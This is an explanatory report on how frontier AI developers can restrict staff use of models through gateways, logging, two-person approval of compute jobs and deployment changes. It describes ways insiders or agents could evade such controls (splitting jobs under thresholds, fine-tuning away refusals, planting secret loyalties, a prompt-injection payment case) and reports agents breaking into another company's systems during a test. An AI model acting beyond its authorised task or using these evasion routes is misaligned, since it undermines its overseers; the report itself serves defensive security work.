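# Access controls, usage logging and two-person rules for staff who use frontier AI models

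## What staff at AI companies can do with frontier models, and why it might be restricted

Frontier developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Their employees use new models before anyone else and sometimes use versions without the public product's restrictions. Staff access controls are the rules and technical barriers that determine which employees may use which models, start large computing jobs or change the service that customers receive. Usage logs record what those employees did, and approval rules prevent anyone from taking certain actions alone. Banks and armed forces used such measures to guard against misuse by insiders long before AI. An insider here is anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, including contractors and executives.

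### What an employee may be able to do

The most common power is querying a model, which means giving it instructions and receiving its output, either in a chat window or by running it as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with software tools. Customers do the same, but staff can also query models that the company has not released. Some can use a helpful-only model, a version trained or configured without the usual refusals and safety filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview mentions such a version. It is useful for testing, because a tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a virology trial that compared people using the helpful-only Mythos Preview with people using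 an older model and people using none. An employee could presumably get the same help from the helpful-only version for purposes other than testing.

Some employees can launch large training or inference jobs. A training job sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an employee who can run one can remove the model's refusals or plant behaviour that nobody asked for. An inference job runs a finished model, possibly in many copies at once, so an employee who can direct a large share of the company's chips can get far more work done than one who can only use a chat window.

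Developers can pause training runs and other internal work on their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. In August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it also paused internal activities involving its unreleased Astra model if those activities did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that certain larger runs stayed on hold until the company had set new requirements, and that a large one restarted on 28 August. The training pauses were a response to concern about what models might do unprompted. OpenAI gives the dates and conditions but not which employees could start or restart a run, which is the information needed to assess the risk of misuse by staff.

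Changing a live deployment affects the most people. Besides its weights, a deployed model has a system prompt (standing instructions that it receives before the user's message), safety filters that screen requests and answers, and routing rules that decide which version serves which customer, and somebody maintains each of these. For Astra, OpenAI describes refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers, and stricter behaviour for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

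A model's configuration can determine which tasks it will do. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An employee who can edit that configuration, or reroute an account, might give a chosen customer the unblocked behaviour without training anything. A less noticeable edit to a system prompt could bias the advice that millions of people receive.

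### Internal deployment: the case of Mythos Preview

Internal deployment means making a model available for use only within the company that developed it. For example, Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. During that time, employees could use a model able to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that have no fix because the software's makers do not know about them) in major operating systems and web browsers. Even after the announcement, Anthropic kept the model from general release, largely because of those abilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

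Before launching the model internally, the company held a 24-hour review, its first, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The review checked the model's behavior, so a manager would learn little from it about what an employee might do with a well-behaved model.

The time a model spends in internal use before release varies considerably. Delaney and colleagues report roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, their only figure is an outside tester's three weeks of access, and they note that internal use may have lasted longer. Much of this time goes to safety testing, but companies can also have a commercial motive to keep a model internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that once models can do the work of engineers and researchers, a company may gain more from using its best model than from selling it to competitors.

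### The argument for restricting insiders

Some of the reasons for restricting staff access apply in any workplace with dangerous materials. Delaney and colleagues list three harms that a rogue insider could cause with internal models: sabotaging the company's research, misusing the models directly (for example, in a large cyberattack or to develop a biological weapon) and stealing the weights. The insider might act out of grievance or ideology, or because a foreign state recruited them.

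Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more ambitious case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. They start from the premise that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or warn somebody. Sometimes very few people have to agree (they cite a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten soldiers), but then many others must fail to intervene.

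Suppose AI systems surpass the best human experts in cyber offence, weapons development, persuasion and political strategy. The authors think a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of them by 2030, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Whoever directed those copies would need far fewer people to cooperate.

This would be less alarming if everyone had the same systems, because rivals could check one another. The argument therefore depends on exclusive access, and the authors expect access to narrow both between companies and within them. Rising costs and faster AI-driven research could leave only one or a few companies in the lead, as could a government decision to centralise development. Within a company, most staff would be denied access to the most dangerous abilities for safety reasons, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, citing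 productivity or legal liability. Automation would narrow access further, because many researchers have access today for their work and would no longer need it once AI does the research.

A small group in this position could use its models to hack military systems, or to plan a campaign against the constitutional checks on a head of state it supported. It could also train the next generation of models to be secretly loyal to it, which would spread that loyalty wherever customers installed them. Outsiders might not know that the models had these capabilities. When the paper was written, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, though California and New York have since passed laws that touch on internal use.

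This argument is about systems much stronger than those of April 2025, as the authors say. They support it with scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, but nobody has used AI in this way. The weakest part is perhaps the assumption that one group would have a large and lasting lead, because a rival with a similar model could detect or block much of what the scenarios describe. The authors reply that a single leading company makes the danger worse but is not necessary for it. The steps of the argument about access inside a company are less speculative, because helpful-only models exist, staff use new models before the public does, and executives have authority over the people who run the controls.

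### A lone employee, a colluding group, and the leadership

Which controls are worth having depends on who the insider is. An employee acting alone is the easiest to stop. Narrow access rights keep most staff away from dangerous models, a second-approval rule prevents the employee from completing certain actions alone, and a log may reveal the rest. These controls are weakest against actions that need no approval, such as an ordinary-looking query from someone whose job includes such queries. An employee backed by a foreign intelligence service is harder still to stop. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard could not defend against sophisticated insiders.

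Colluding staff can defeat approval rules by approving each other's requests. Davidson and his co-authors concede that two people could conspire to get past code review, with one writing the code for a hidden loyalty and the other approving it. A company can make such a group harder to assemble by drawing approvers from different teams or requiring more of them. It can also give the records to a reviewer the group did not choose.

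Leaders have the authority to weaken controls, so they do not have to evade them. A chief executive can order an exemption, replace the head of security or shut down a logging system to save money, and each of these can pass for a normal business decision. Controls that leaders oversee therefore offer weak protection against them. The remaining protection comes from arrangements they cannot change by themselves, such as a contract with a government, a truly independent board, or a copy of the records held by an outside auditor.

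Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but gives three reasons for building them anyway. First, removing a well-established and well-justified safeguard takes effort and gives others a chance to resist. Second, some leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so modest barriers would deter them. Third, nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in agreeing now that no small group should be able to. The second reason may be right, but it is a conjecture about leaders' character that a company could hardly test.

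### Four basic controls

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its current task needs, as when a hotel gives a cleaner a card that opens the rooms on one floor during one shift. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the principle to software processes as well as human users, which matters at a company where agents act on employees' behalf. At a frontier developer, a person who tests chemistry refusals would get the helpful-only model for the length of the test, but not the weights. Least privilege also makes access easier to withdraw. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. A company can obey such an order precisely only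 if it knows what each person has access to.

Under a two-person rule, the system blocks a sensitive action until a second person approves it. A bank vault with two locks works this way when different people hold the keys. The Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* requires two authorised people with separate cards, keys or PINs. NIST's *two-person control* entry, written for the handling of sensitive material, sets a stricter standard, under which each person must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. An engineer who approves a training job without understanding it therefore adds little protection. NIST's wider catalogue of security controls, reprinted by G5 Cybersecurity as *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the duty among people to reduce collusion. It also warns organisations to consider emergencies, when waiting for a second approval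 could itself do harm.

Separation of duties requires different people to request, approve, carry out and audit a task. In a well-run accounts office, one person enters an invoice, another signs the payment and a third checks the bank statement. The two-person rule requires two people for a single action, whereas separation of duties divides a whole process among people who each see only part of it. Davidson and his co-authors apply separation of duties to model training. One team could write the document specifying how a model should behave, a second could write the code that turns such documents into training data, a third could produce the data for a particular model, and a fourth could train it. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty into the model.

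An audit log is a record of who did what, when and with which system, kept for later review. A pharmacy's register of controlled drugs is similar. Staff record each withdrawal with a name and a time, and an inspector can compare the entries with the stock on the shelf. The register deters theft and helps investigators afterwards but does not physically prevent it, so it fails if nobody reads it or if the thief can rewrite it. Pharmacists have long used bound books with numbered pages so that a missing page is obvious. Engineers call a log with the same property tamper-evident.

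### What Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend

Most of the authors' advice on access and records combines these four ideas. They recommend that developers:

- restrict models without guardrails, perhaps by making one for each evaluation that needs it and deleting it afterwards;
- route internal use through interfaces that keep logs, and review the logs against each user's role and official duties;
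- require permission from several parties, for instance by training models to decline research with both good and bad uses until several people have signed off;
- demand more signatures and a deeper review for projects that use a lot of computing power;
- divide model development among teams, and have more than one person review all the code that goes into it;
- guard the weights against tampering, and store a digital fingerprint of them in several safe places;
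- save logs and transcripts and share them with several trusted parties whenever a powerful capability is not itself shared.

The fingerprint in this list is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. If the file changes, the program produces a different hash, so staff can compute it again later to confirm that the weights have not changed since training.

The authors acknowledge that many of these measures would slow research down, and that logs create legal exposure because a court can demand them. They also see no clear way to tell legitimate requests from illegitimate ones in AI research, where an auditor studying hidden loyalties has to do some of the same things as a person planting them. For such cases, they suggest that a company could either allow the work by default, log it and review it carefully afterwards, or have its models decline the work until several people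 have signed off.

Applied carelessly, least privilege could create the exclusive access that the authors fear. A company that responds to a dangerous model by limiting access to its five most senior people protects itself against several hundred possible lone offenders, but it also gives its leaders exclusive access. The authors therefore want capabilities shared as widely as safety allows. They recommend that models good at strategy usually go to the public. Where that is unsafe, they want a large number of employees, the board, auditors and parts of government to have the same level of access as the company's executives. For military capabilities, they ask instead that several government bodies oversee the work. The number of people with access is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own. It also matters whether any of them can act unrecorded, and whether anyone outside the small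 group can see what it does.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Companies publish system cards and security policies, which are first-hand but selective. Surveys put the same questions to several developers. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asks whether a company grants helpful-only access only for a limited time and to staff with a legitimate research need, and whether it logs all internal inputs and outputs and keeps them for at least 30 days. A yes to either shows that the company says it has a rule, but not how many requests it turned down or whether the log was complete. Outside reviews and incident reports give better evidence of what companies do in practice, though an incident becomes known only if somebody notices it. Hospitals, banks and software firms have tested similar controls for longer, but on different work. Laws show what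 a company must do or disclose, which may differ from what its systems enforce.

Little of this evidence measures the controls directly. Forethought proposes doing so by having testers try, under realistic conditions, to obtain a guardrail-free model without permission and to build a hidden loyalty into a model without reviewers noticing. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how many people have each level of access and the results of security tests that simulate a malicious insider. They recommend that companies send this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because an employee who knew exactly how the monitoring worked could plan around it. If developers follow that advice, the public will not see the most informative results.

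## Limiting which employees can use the strongest models

Least privilege limits staff only if some system can block their requests. At a frontier developer, that system could be a gateway, a server that every staff query has to pass through before it reaches a model. The idea comes from ordinary corporate security. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* sets out the general design, which is called zero trust because it assumes an attacker may already be inside the network. A request from a company office therefore deserves no more trust than one from a café. This approach suits the insider problem because insiders already have access to the network.

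### What happens to a query

A gateway for staff use of models would work roughly like this:

1. The employee logs in with a credential that is hard to lend or copy, such as a physical security key, so the gateway can tell which person is asking.
2. The gateway checks the device. A correct login fails if it comes from a laptop that the company does not manage or that lacks current security updates.
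3. The query goes through the same gateway whichever model the employee wants, because the servers that run the models accept connections from nowhere else.
4. A separate program, the policy decision point, compares the request with the company's rules. It considers the employee's role, the model and the stated purpose, and returns a yes or a no, which the gateway enforces.
5. A yes produces a token, a digital pass that works for one person, one model and one purpose. It expires after a set time, and the employee then has to ask again.

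NIST describes most of these controls in general terms. The system grants access one session at a time, and permission to use one resource does not extend to another. The decision can also depend on the time of day, the person's location and any departure from their usual behaviour. Because one program makes all the access decisions, security staff can change a rule once instead of altering every tool that calls a model. Companies can buy the parts, as NIST and 24 collaborators did when they built 19 zero trust architectures from commercial products.

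Purpose is the least reliable input to the policy program because the employee supplies it. The program can confirm that a project exists and that its manager listed the employee as a member, but not that the employee's questions will be about the project.

### Ways around the gateway

NIST compares the space behind a gateway to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint counts as trusted. The gateway cannot apply rules to people once they are past it, and it does not stop people who get in another way.

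Employees can get around the gateway in several ways. Someone who can copy a model's weights, or load them on a research cluster (a group of machines on which staff run experiments), can query the model directly. Less obviously, an employee who is denied access to a helpful-only model at the gateway could make one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Forethought points out that technical staff often fine-tune models for their research. It suggests logging every fine-tuning run or automatically testing each resulting model, but concedes that it might be possible to game the tests.

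A more mundane problem is the shared key. A key is a string, much like a password, that a program sends with each query. If forty people use one key, the gateway treats them as a single user, so it can't apply their individual roles and the log can't show who sent each query. People who leave the team can also keep using the key until somebody changes it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an alternative in which each program receives its own short-lived identity, which the system replaces automatically.

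The gateway also has to control how employees configure a model, not just which model they use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal users may be able to edit system prompts or change which tools a model can reach. The same model could therefore behave quite differently for two employees who both have permission to use it.

To close these routes, a company would have to let only the gateway reach the machines that hold the weights, and make researchers work through tools the company controls. Google is working towards something like this for its production systems, which serve customers. Engineers would use tools that make predictable changes instead of accessing those systems directly. Research is harder to restrict this way, because researchers who study a model's inner workings need far more than its text inputs and outputs. Some of them will probably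 always need access that a chat gateway cannot provide, and the company has to record and limit that access separately.

### Roles, attributes and expiry

The policy program can use role-based rules, which attach permissions to jobs. Every chemistry evaluator then gets the same models, and a manager can check a list of names to see who can use the helpful-only version. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, say that roles make such reviews easier, but report complaints that they are hard to set up and too rigid for fast-changing organisations. Roles are also poorly suited to conditions such as the time of day. If a company wants different permissions for evaluators on and off shift, in three offices, for four models, it needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 roles instead of one. Kuhn and colleagues call this role explosion and say that a large organisation may need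 thousands of roles.

Attribute-based rules avoid this by testing facts about the person, the device and the circumstances of the request. A rule might allow a query if the person is an evaluator, has finished safety training, is using a managed laptop and belongs to an open project. But rules can multiply too. Kuhn and colleagues put the maximum at 2ⁿ rules for n attributes, which is 1,024 for ten yes-or-no attributes and more than a million for twenty. No company would write that many, but even a few hundred interacting rules are hard to read. There is also no list of names to review, so to learn who can use a model, the company has to run the rules against every employee, and the answer may be different next week. An out-of-date personnel record can give the wrong person access without anybody noticing.

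Time-limited access reduces standing access, meaning permissions that people hold whether or not they are using them. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes standing access to the difficulty of automatically updating permissions when an employee's circumstances change. For example, someone might join a testing team for a month, then move to a product team and keep the testing team's access. The UK's Cabinet Office calls this privilege creep. Under its guidance, line managers should have access removed when staff no longer need it, and critical accounts that are not time-limited should have a documented periodic review.

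Expiry does not help a company decide who should get a grant, and it does not prevent misuse while the grant lasts. Frequent requests also wear approvers down. South warns that people who face thousands of authorisation requests from agents will start approving them by reflex, and a team lead with thirty requests a day might do the same. Long jobs can also outlast the token, and if the system renews it automatically to keep the job running, the employee has standing access again.

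The three methods work better together. An organization can use roles to decide who may request access, attributes to check the circumstances of each request, and time limits to end the access it grants.

### An illustrative company of 3,000

Suppose a company with 3,000 staff sorts its models into released, unreleased and helpful-only tiers. All numbers in this example are invented for illustration. At first, all staff can use the released models, the 1,800 technical staff can use the unreleased ones, and 400 researchers can use the helpful-only ones, all with no time limit. The company then puts all its models behind a gateway and leaves the released ones open to all staff. Only the 200 people who build and test the unreleased models every day keep permanent access to them, and nobody keeps permanent access to the helpful-only models.

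A researcher wants to measure how much a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. At nine on a Monday, she logs in with her security key on a company laptop and requests the helpful-only version for eight hours, giving her project's number. The policy program confirms that she is one of 120 people whose role allows such a request, that her safety training is current and that the project covers this model. Her team lead approves the request, and she receives a token that lasts until five.

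In the afternoon, an employee tries her access token on the helpful-only version of a different model, and the gateway refuses because the token doesn't cover that model. The token expires at five while her test script is still running, so the script's next query fails. She can request access again on Tuesday. The log will then show two grants for one experiment, and a reviewer can check whether the experiment needed both.

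| Tier | Standing access before | Standing access after | Others who may request a grant | People with access on a typical working day, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | 3,000 | 3,000 | none | 3,000 |
| Unreleased models | 1,800 | 200 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Helpful-only models | 400 | 0 | 120 | 12 |

*All figures are illustrative. The last column assumes that each of the 1,600 takes a one-week grant every four weeks, and that each of the 120 takes a one-day grant on two of the month's 20 working days.*

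Measured in person-days, access to helpful-only models fell by 97%. Before the gateway, 400 researchers had access on 20 working days a month, or 8,000 person-days. With the gateway, 120 people have access on two days a month each, or 240 person-days. Someone who steals a laptop, or a disgruntled researcher, is therefore much less likely to have live access.

The zero in the table may be wrong. If 150 researchers can still fine-tune unreleased models on a cluster that nobody monitors, each of them can in practice have a helpful-only model at any time. Gateway administrators may be able to issue themselves tokens, so they belong in the count too. A useful count would include everyone who could obtain the model by any route without another person's permission. Even with an accurate count, the company would need logs to know what the researcher asked during her eight hours.

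### Apollo's proposals on who may use internal models, and for what

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes that each developer write an internal usage policy stating which employees may use which internal models and under what conditions. Staff would have to agree to the policy, much as customers agree to terms of service. Access would depend on need, so selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, would have full access, while people in product or sales might have limited access or none. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable.

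A company would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test each new model against them before staff could use it. An internal board would use the results to decide who may use the model and for what work. Stix and colleagues divide that work by how much of it the model does alone: giving light help with an employee's own tasks, taking over part of a project, or working independently, possibly in place of whole teams. They suggest capping the share of critical code that a model may write by itself, limiting the number of queries, using access tokens that expire, training staff before they get access, and barring any employee from running large fine-tuning jobs unmonitored. The board would review usage daily and audit permissions regularly, especially after a near miss.

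Apollo was mainly worried about a model that secretly pursues its own goals, which explains some of the report's emphasis, such as the cap on code written by models. Stix and colleagues treat rogue employees as outside the report's scope, though they note that the same restrictions could help there too. The report therefore contains little about cleared researchers who misuse a model that the policy allows them to use. Stix and colleagues are blunter about leaders, and expect little or no meaningful oversight if only a chief executive or a small leadership group can use a model. They call the framework a first prototype, and they had little public information about what companies were already doing.

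### Agents that act for an employee

Stix and colleagues also want the usage policy to cover AI systems as users. An employee can start an agent that queries other models for hours, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says internal systems may be able to read private code and launch training runs. The gateway then has to determine whose permissions apply.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee has used its permissions to get data that their own don't allow. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Similarly, any internal agent that can query a helpful-only model gives employees without access to that model another way around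 the gateway.

The paper recommends that the agent act with the employee's permissions, not its own higher ones. That is right when the employee has less access than the agent, but it allows too much when the employee has more. The researcher with the eight-hour grant might also start an agent to tidy her calendar, and that agent would get access to the helpful-only model without needing it. A safer rule would let an agent do only what both the employee's permissions and the task allow.

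Such limits are easily lost when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The first agent, which only has permission to read, passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on that restriction. The payment service pays because the credential it receives is valid. It can check who is calling, but not whether the user allowed the payment. An insider could exploit this by planting an instruction in a document that the agent of a colleague with more access is going to read. Some proposals reviewed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) write the limits into the credential and use cryptography to stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received.

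When an employee's access expires, any agents she has running must lose it too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when a company withdraws a permission in the middle of a task, the change must interrupt the agents at work, so checking permissions only at the start is not enough. It also describes orphaned instances, which are agents that keep running after their supervising agent has been shut down. In the example company, the researcher's grant ends at five only if it also ends for any agents she started and any agents those started in turn.

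If an agent logs in as the employee, investigators cannot establish which of them sent a query, and an employee who did something wrong can blame the agent. South reports that agents often do act in ways that a service cannot distinguish from the user's. South recommends credentials that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. Under a similar standard in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for the action. If an agent has its own identity, the company can give it narrower permissions than its owner and cut off its access without locking the owner out. Linking that identity to a named person makes someone accountable for what the agent did.

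A frontier developer has a relatively easy version of this problem. South finds that existing standards work well for agents that use internal tools within one company, but less well when agents create further agents or when one agent serves a group. An agent in a team's chat channel takes requests from people with different permissions, and South knows of no widely used protocol for that. The basic questions were still open in February 2026, when NIST asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, in the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

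### Does narrow access put power in too few hands?

A gateway that works well can produce the exclusive access that Forethought fears. In the example company, hundreds of researchers no longer see day to day what a helpful-only model can do, while executives may remain exempt from the gateway and its logs. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* raises a similar concern about the limited release of Mythos Preview, which strengthened important defenders but let a few private actors decide who could use a strategically important technology and who could prepare for it.

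The usual reply is to give equally capable models to people who have a reason to object. Forethought argues that employees and auditors should have models that are good at AI research, because otherwise someone could plant a secret loyalty by methods nobody else could detect. It says models that are good at hacking should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Within a company, it would exclude executives and the staff who do a model's final training from that group, since they are the best placed to plant a loyalty. Several developers with similar models could also use them to monitor one another's systems where the stakes are high, but this would not work if one developer were far ahead. Two teams inside one company could do the same on a smaller scale if they reported to different managers.

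Giving safety staff and auditors access to the strongest models adds risk, because each of them might misuse or leak a model. The risk is smaller if they use the same gateway as everyone else, with the same logs and time limits.

Employees with access to the same model can also differ in what they can do with it, because a model can do much better with more computing power, and senior figures influence how a company divides that power. Forethought cites OpenAI's o1, whose score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used more computing power to answer. An auditor with the same model as the chief executive but a hundredth of the chips would be at a serious disadvantage.

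The company of 3,000 could reserve 20 of its 120 places for safety staff who do not report to the head of research, and guarantee them a share of the chips. It could also give outside auditors the same terms and send the chief executive's queries through the gateway like everyone else's. Outsiders could judge this arrangement only if they knew about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists who has access to internal models among the things developers might disclose. It warns that details of how staff use the models could give competitors ideas. A count of the people in each tier would presumably reveal much less.

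## Requiring a second person to approve large compute jobs and deployment changes

A gateway can keep most employees away from a model, but the staff who start training runs and update the live service still need access that their colleagues lack. A two-person rule limits what they can do alone. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* proposed such a rule for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models.

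### Anthropic's 2023 proposal

In this design, nobody has persistent access to the environments the live product depends on. An engineer who needs to get in asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access that expires. Anthropic, which was still putting these controls in place itself, called this multi-party authorization. It pointed out that large technology companies already used it to guard against insider threats, and argued that young AI companies without large budgets could do the same.

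The post does not specify who may approve access, how long it lasts or, probably most importantly, what the engineer may do with it. A colleague who approves two hours on a production server has in effect agreed to whatever the engineer does there in that time. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, recommends approving single actions where possible, through tools that each do one narrow thing, because the approver then knows much better what they are authorising. For example, a colleague can judge a request to replace one system prompt with another, but has almost nothing to judge in a request to log in to the machine that stores the prompts. The chapter would keep broad approvals for unusual work that no tool covers.

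### A large compute job, step by step

Single-action approval suits compute jobs because a cluster already has a scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which chips. The company has to choose a threshold above which a job needs a second person's approval. A limit on the number of chips is simple but misleading, since 100 chips running for 50 days do as much work as 5,000 chips running for one day. A limit on chip-hours or total operations treats the two jobs alike. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a threshold of 10,000 chip-hours is equivalent to 10,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.4 × 10²² operations.

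An engineer wants to fine-tune an unreleased model on 2,000 chips for 20 hours, which is 40,000 chip-hours. Approval could work like this:

1. She submits a request listing the code, the settings, the dataset, the starting weights and the budget. The request includes a hash of each file, and she signs it with a cryptographic key that only she holds.
2. The approver reads the request and signs the same text with a different key, ideally on a separate phone, so that someone who has taken over the office laptops cannot forge both signatures.
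3. The scheduler checks that the signatures come from two different people and that the hashes match the files it is about to load. If the engineer has changed even one line of code since the approval, the job does not start.
4. While the job runs, the scheduler counts chip-hours, and it stops the job at 40,000. An unused approval expires after a few days.

Researchers have proposed or built most of these parts, usually to address other threats. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists compute limits on experiments as one tool for catching AI agents that misuse a developer's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would run certain workloads on a large cluster only if an authority had signed them as safe. Signing a whole class of jobs in advance would also help inside a company, since a team that runs the same evaluation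 every night could get a single approval for every run.

The closest thing to a test comes from scientific computing. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) evaluated a gate that could block AI agents from launching jobs on a computing cluster. The gate denied all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and none of the 108 legitimate ones. Four coordinators controlled the release of jobs, and two of them acting together could not release one. With only 24 bad launches, blocking all of them is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The gate also could not judge whether a permitted job computed the right thing, and every wrong result the agents reported came from a launch it had allowed.

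A job can also depart from its approved purpose after it starts. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that, besides checking identity at launch, the system should keep comparing an agent's actions with its permitted task. Its prototype typically detected a departure in under a second. In the engineer's case, such a check might stop a fine-tuning job that began copying weights to another machine, but it would not catch a dataset that was harmful from the start and that the approver had failed to read.

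### Splitting a job to stay under the threshold

Suppose the engineer wants to use 60,000 chip-hours without a second person's approval. She can submit seven jobs of 9,000 chip-hours each, all below the threshold. Splitting a training run this way is easy because training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and each job can continue from the previous job's last checkpoint.

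A cumulative budget prevents this. The scheduler adds up the chip-hours she has used over the past 30 days and requires approval for any job that would take the total past 10,000. Her first job runs, but the second would bring the total to 18,000, so the scheduler holds it. The total must include queued and running jobs, because otherwise she could avoid the limit by submitting all seven in the same minute.

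Counting chip-hours by person leaves two gaps. Seven colleagues could submit one job each, or one person could have seven agents do it if each agent has its own budget. An employee could also use 9,000 chip-hours every 30 days, or almost 110,000 a year. The company can close both gaps by also keeping a running total for the model. The total for each job that starts from a checkpoint includes the chip-hours used to fine-tune that checkpoint, regardless of who submitted the earlier jobs or when.

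Somebody has to keep these totals, preferably someone who does not run the scheduler. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for software updates, in which an independent rate-limiting service issues a signed token for each machine due to receive an update. Because the service uses different code from the update tool, a bug in the tool is unlikely to affect it too. A separate team could control a compute budget in the same way, so that nobody who schedules jobs could raise their own allowance.

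Even a perfect compute budget misses small jobs that do a lot of damage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would exempt small clusters, partly because a malicious actor could find that much computing power elsewhere. This reasoning fails inside a frontier developer, where an employee can combine a few chips with weights that nobody outside has. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than training the model did. A size threshold therefore needs a companion rule that applies to jobs of any size. For instance, a second person could have to approve moving altered frontier weights out of the research cluster or serving them to anyone. Researchers could then fine-tune freely on the cluster, as long as it logs what they do.

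### A change to the live service

Google has published the most detailed account of an approval system for deployment. Its data centres run on Borg, software that assigns jobs to machines. According to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that because people could not check each container, they review the source code instead, and machines then check that only reviewed code reaches production.

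Suppose an engineer wants to change a chatbot's system prompt, the kind of edit that xAI blamed in 2025 for its chatbot Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa. Under a process like Google's, the prompt sits in a central repository, and at least one other engineer has to approve the new wording. A build system that the engineers cannot tamper with then packages the prompt and signs a certificate recording the sources and settings used, along with a hash of the result. At deployment, Borg's central controller checks the certificate against the policy for that service. If the package fails the check, it does not receive the credential it needs to communicate with other services, and the job does not start, even if the person deploying it is otherwise authorised.

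Google applies the same review to configuration, so an engineer cannot change how reviewed code behaves by starting it with an unreviewed setting. Changes to a service's policy also require review. At least once a day, another process checks running jobs against the current policies and alerts the owners of any that do not comply. Staff can bypass the deployment check in an emergency, but they must give a justification, and the security team is alerted.

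Google has since put the main ideas into Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification that grades how well an organisation protects its software from tampering. The grades come in two tracks:

| Track and level | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | Record how it built each package |
| Build 2 | Have a hosted build platform sign the record, so that later tampering shows |
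| Build 3 | Harden the platform against tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | Keep source code in a version control system |
| Source 2 | Preserve the full history of changes, with evidence of who made them |
| Source 3 | Enforce its own rules on protected code continuously |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to protected code |

A frontier developer worried about insiders needs the top level of both SLSA's *Build* track and its *Source* track. The *Build* track's signed records offer little protection if one person wrote the source without review, and an insider who can deploy something else can bypass the two-person review at the top of the *Source* track. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists several ways to do this, such as building from an unreviewed experimental branch or passing the build an extra setting that changes the program's behaviour. An insider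 could also edit the list of sources that the checker accepts, so changes to that list need two people as well.

If SLSA's rules were applied to system prompts, an approval would cover only the final version, so an author who changed a sentence after the review would need a new approval. Each approval would also apply to only one place, so a prompt that a colleague approved for an internal test would need another approval before public release.

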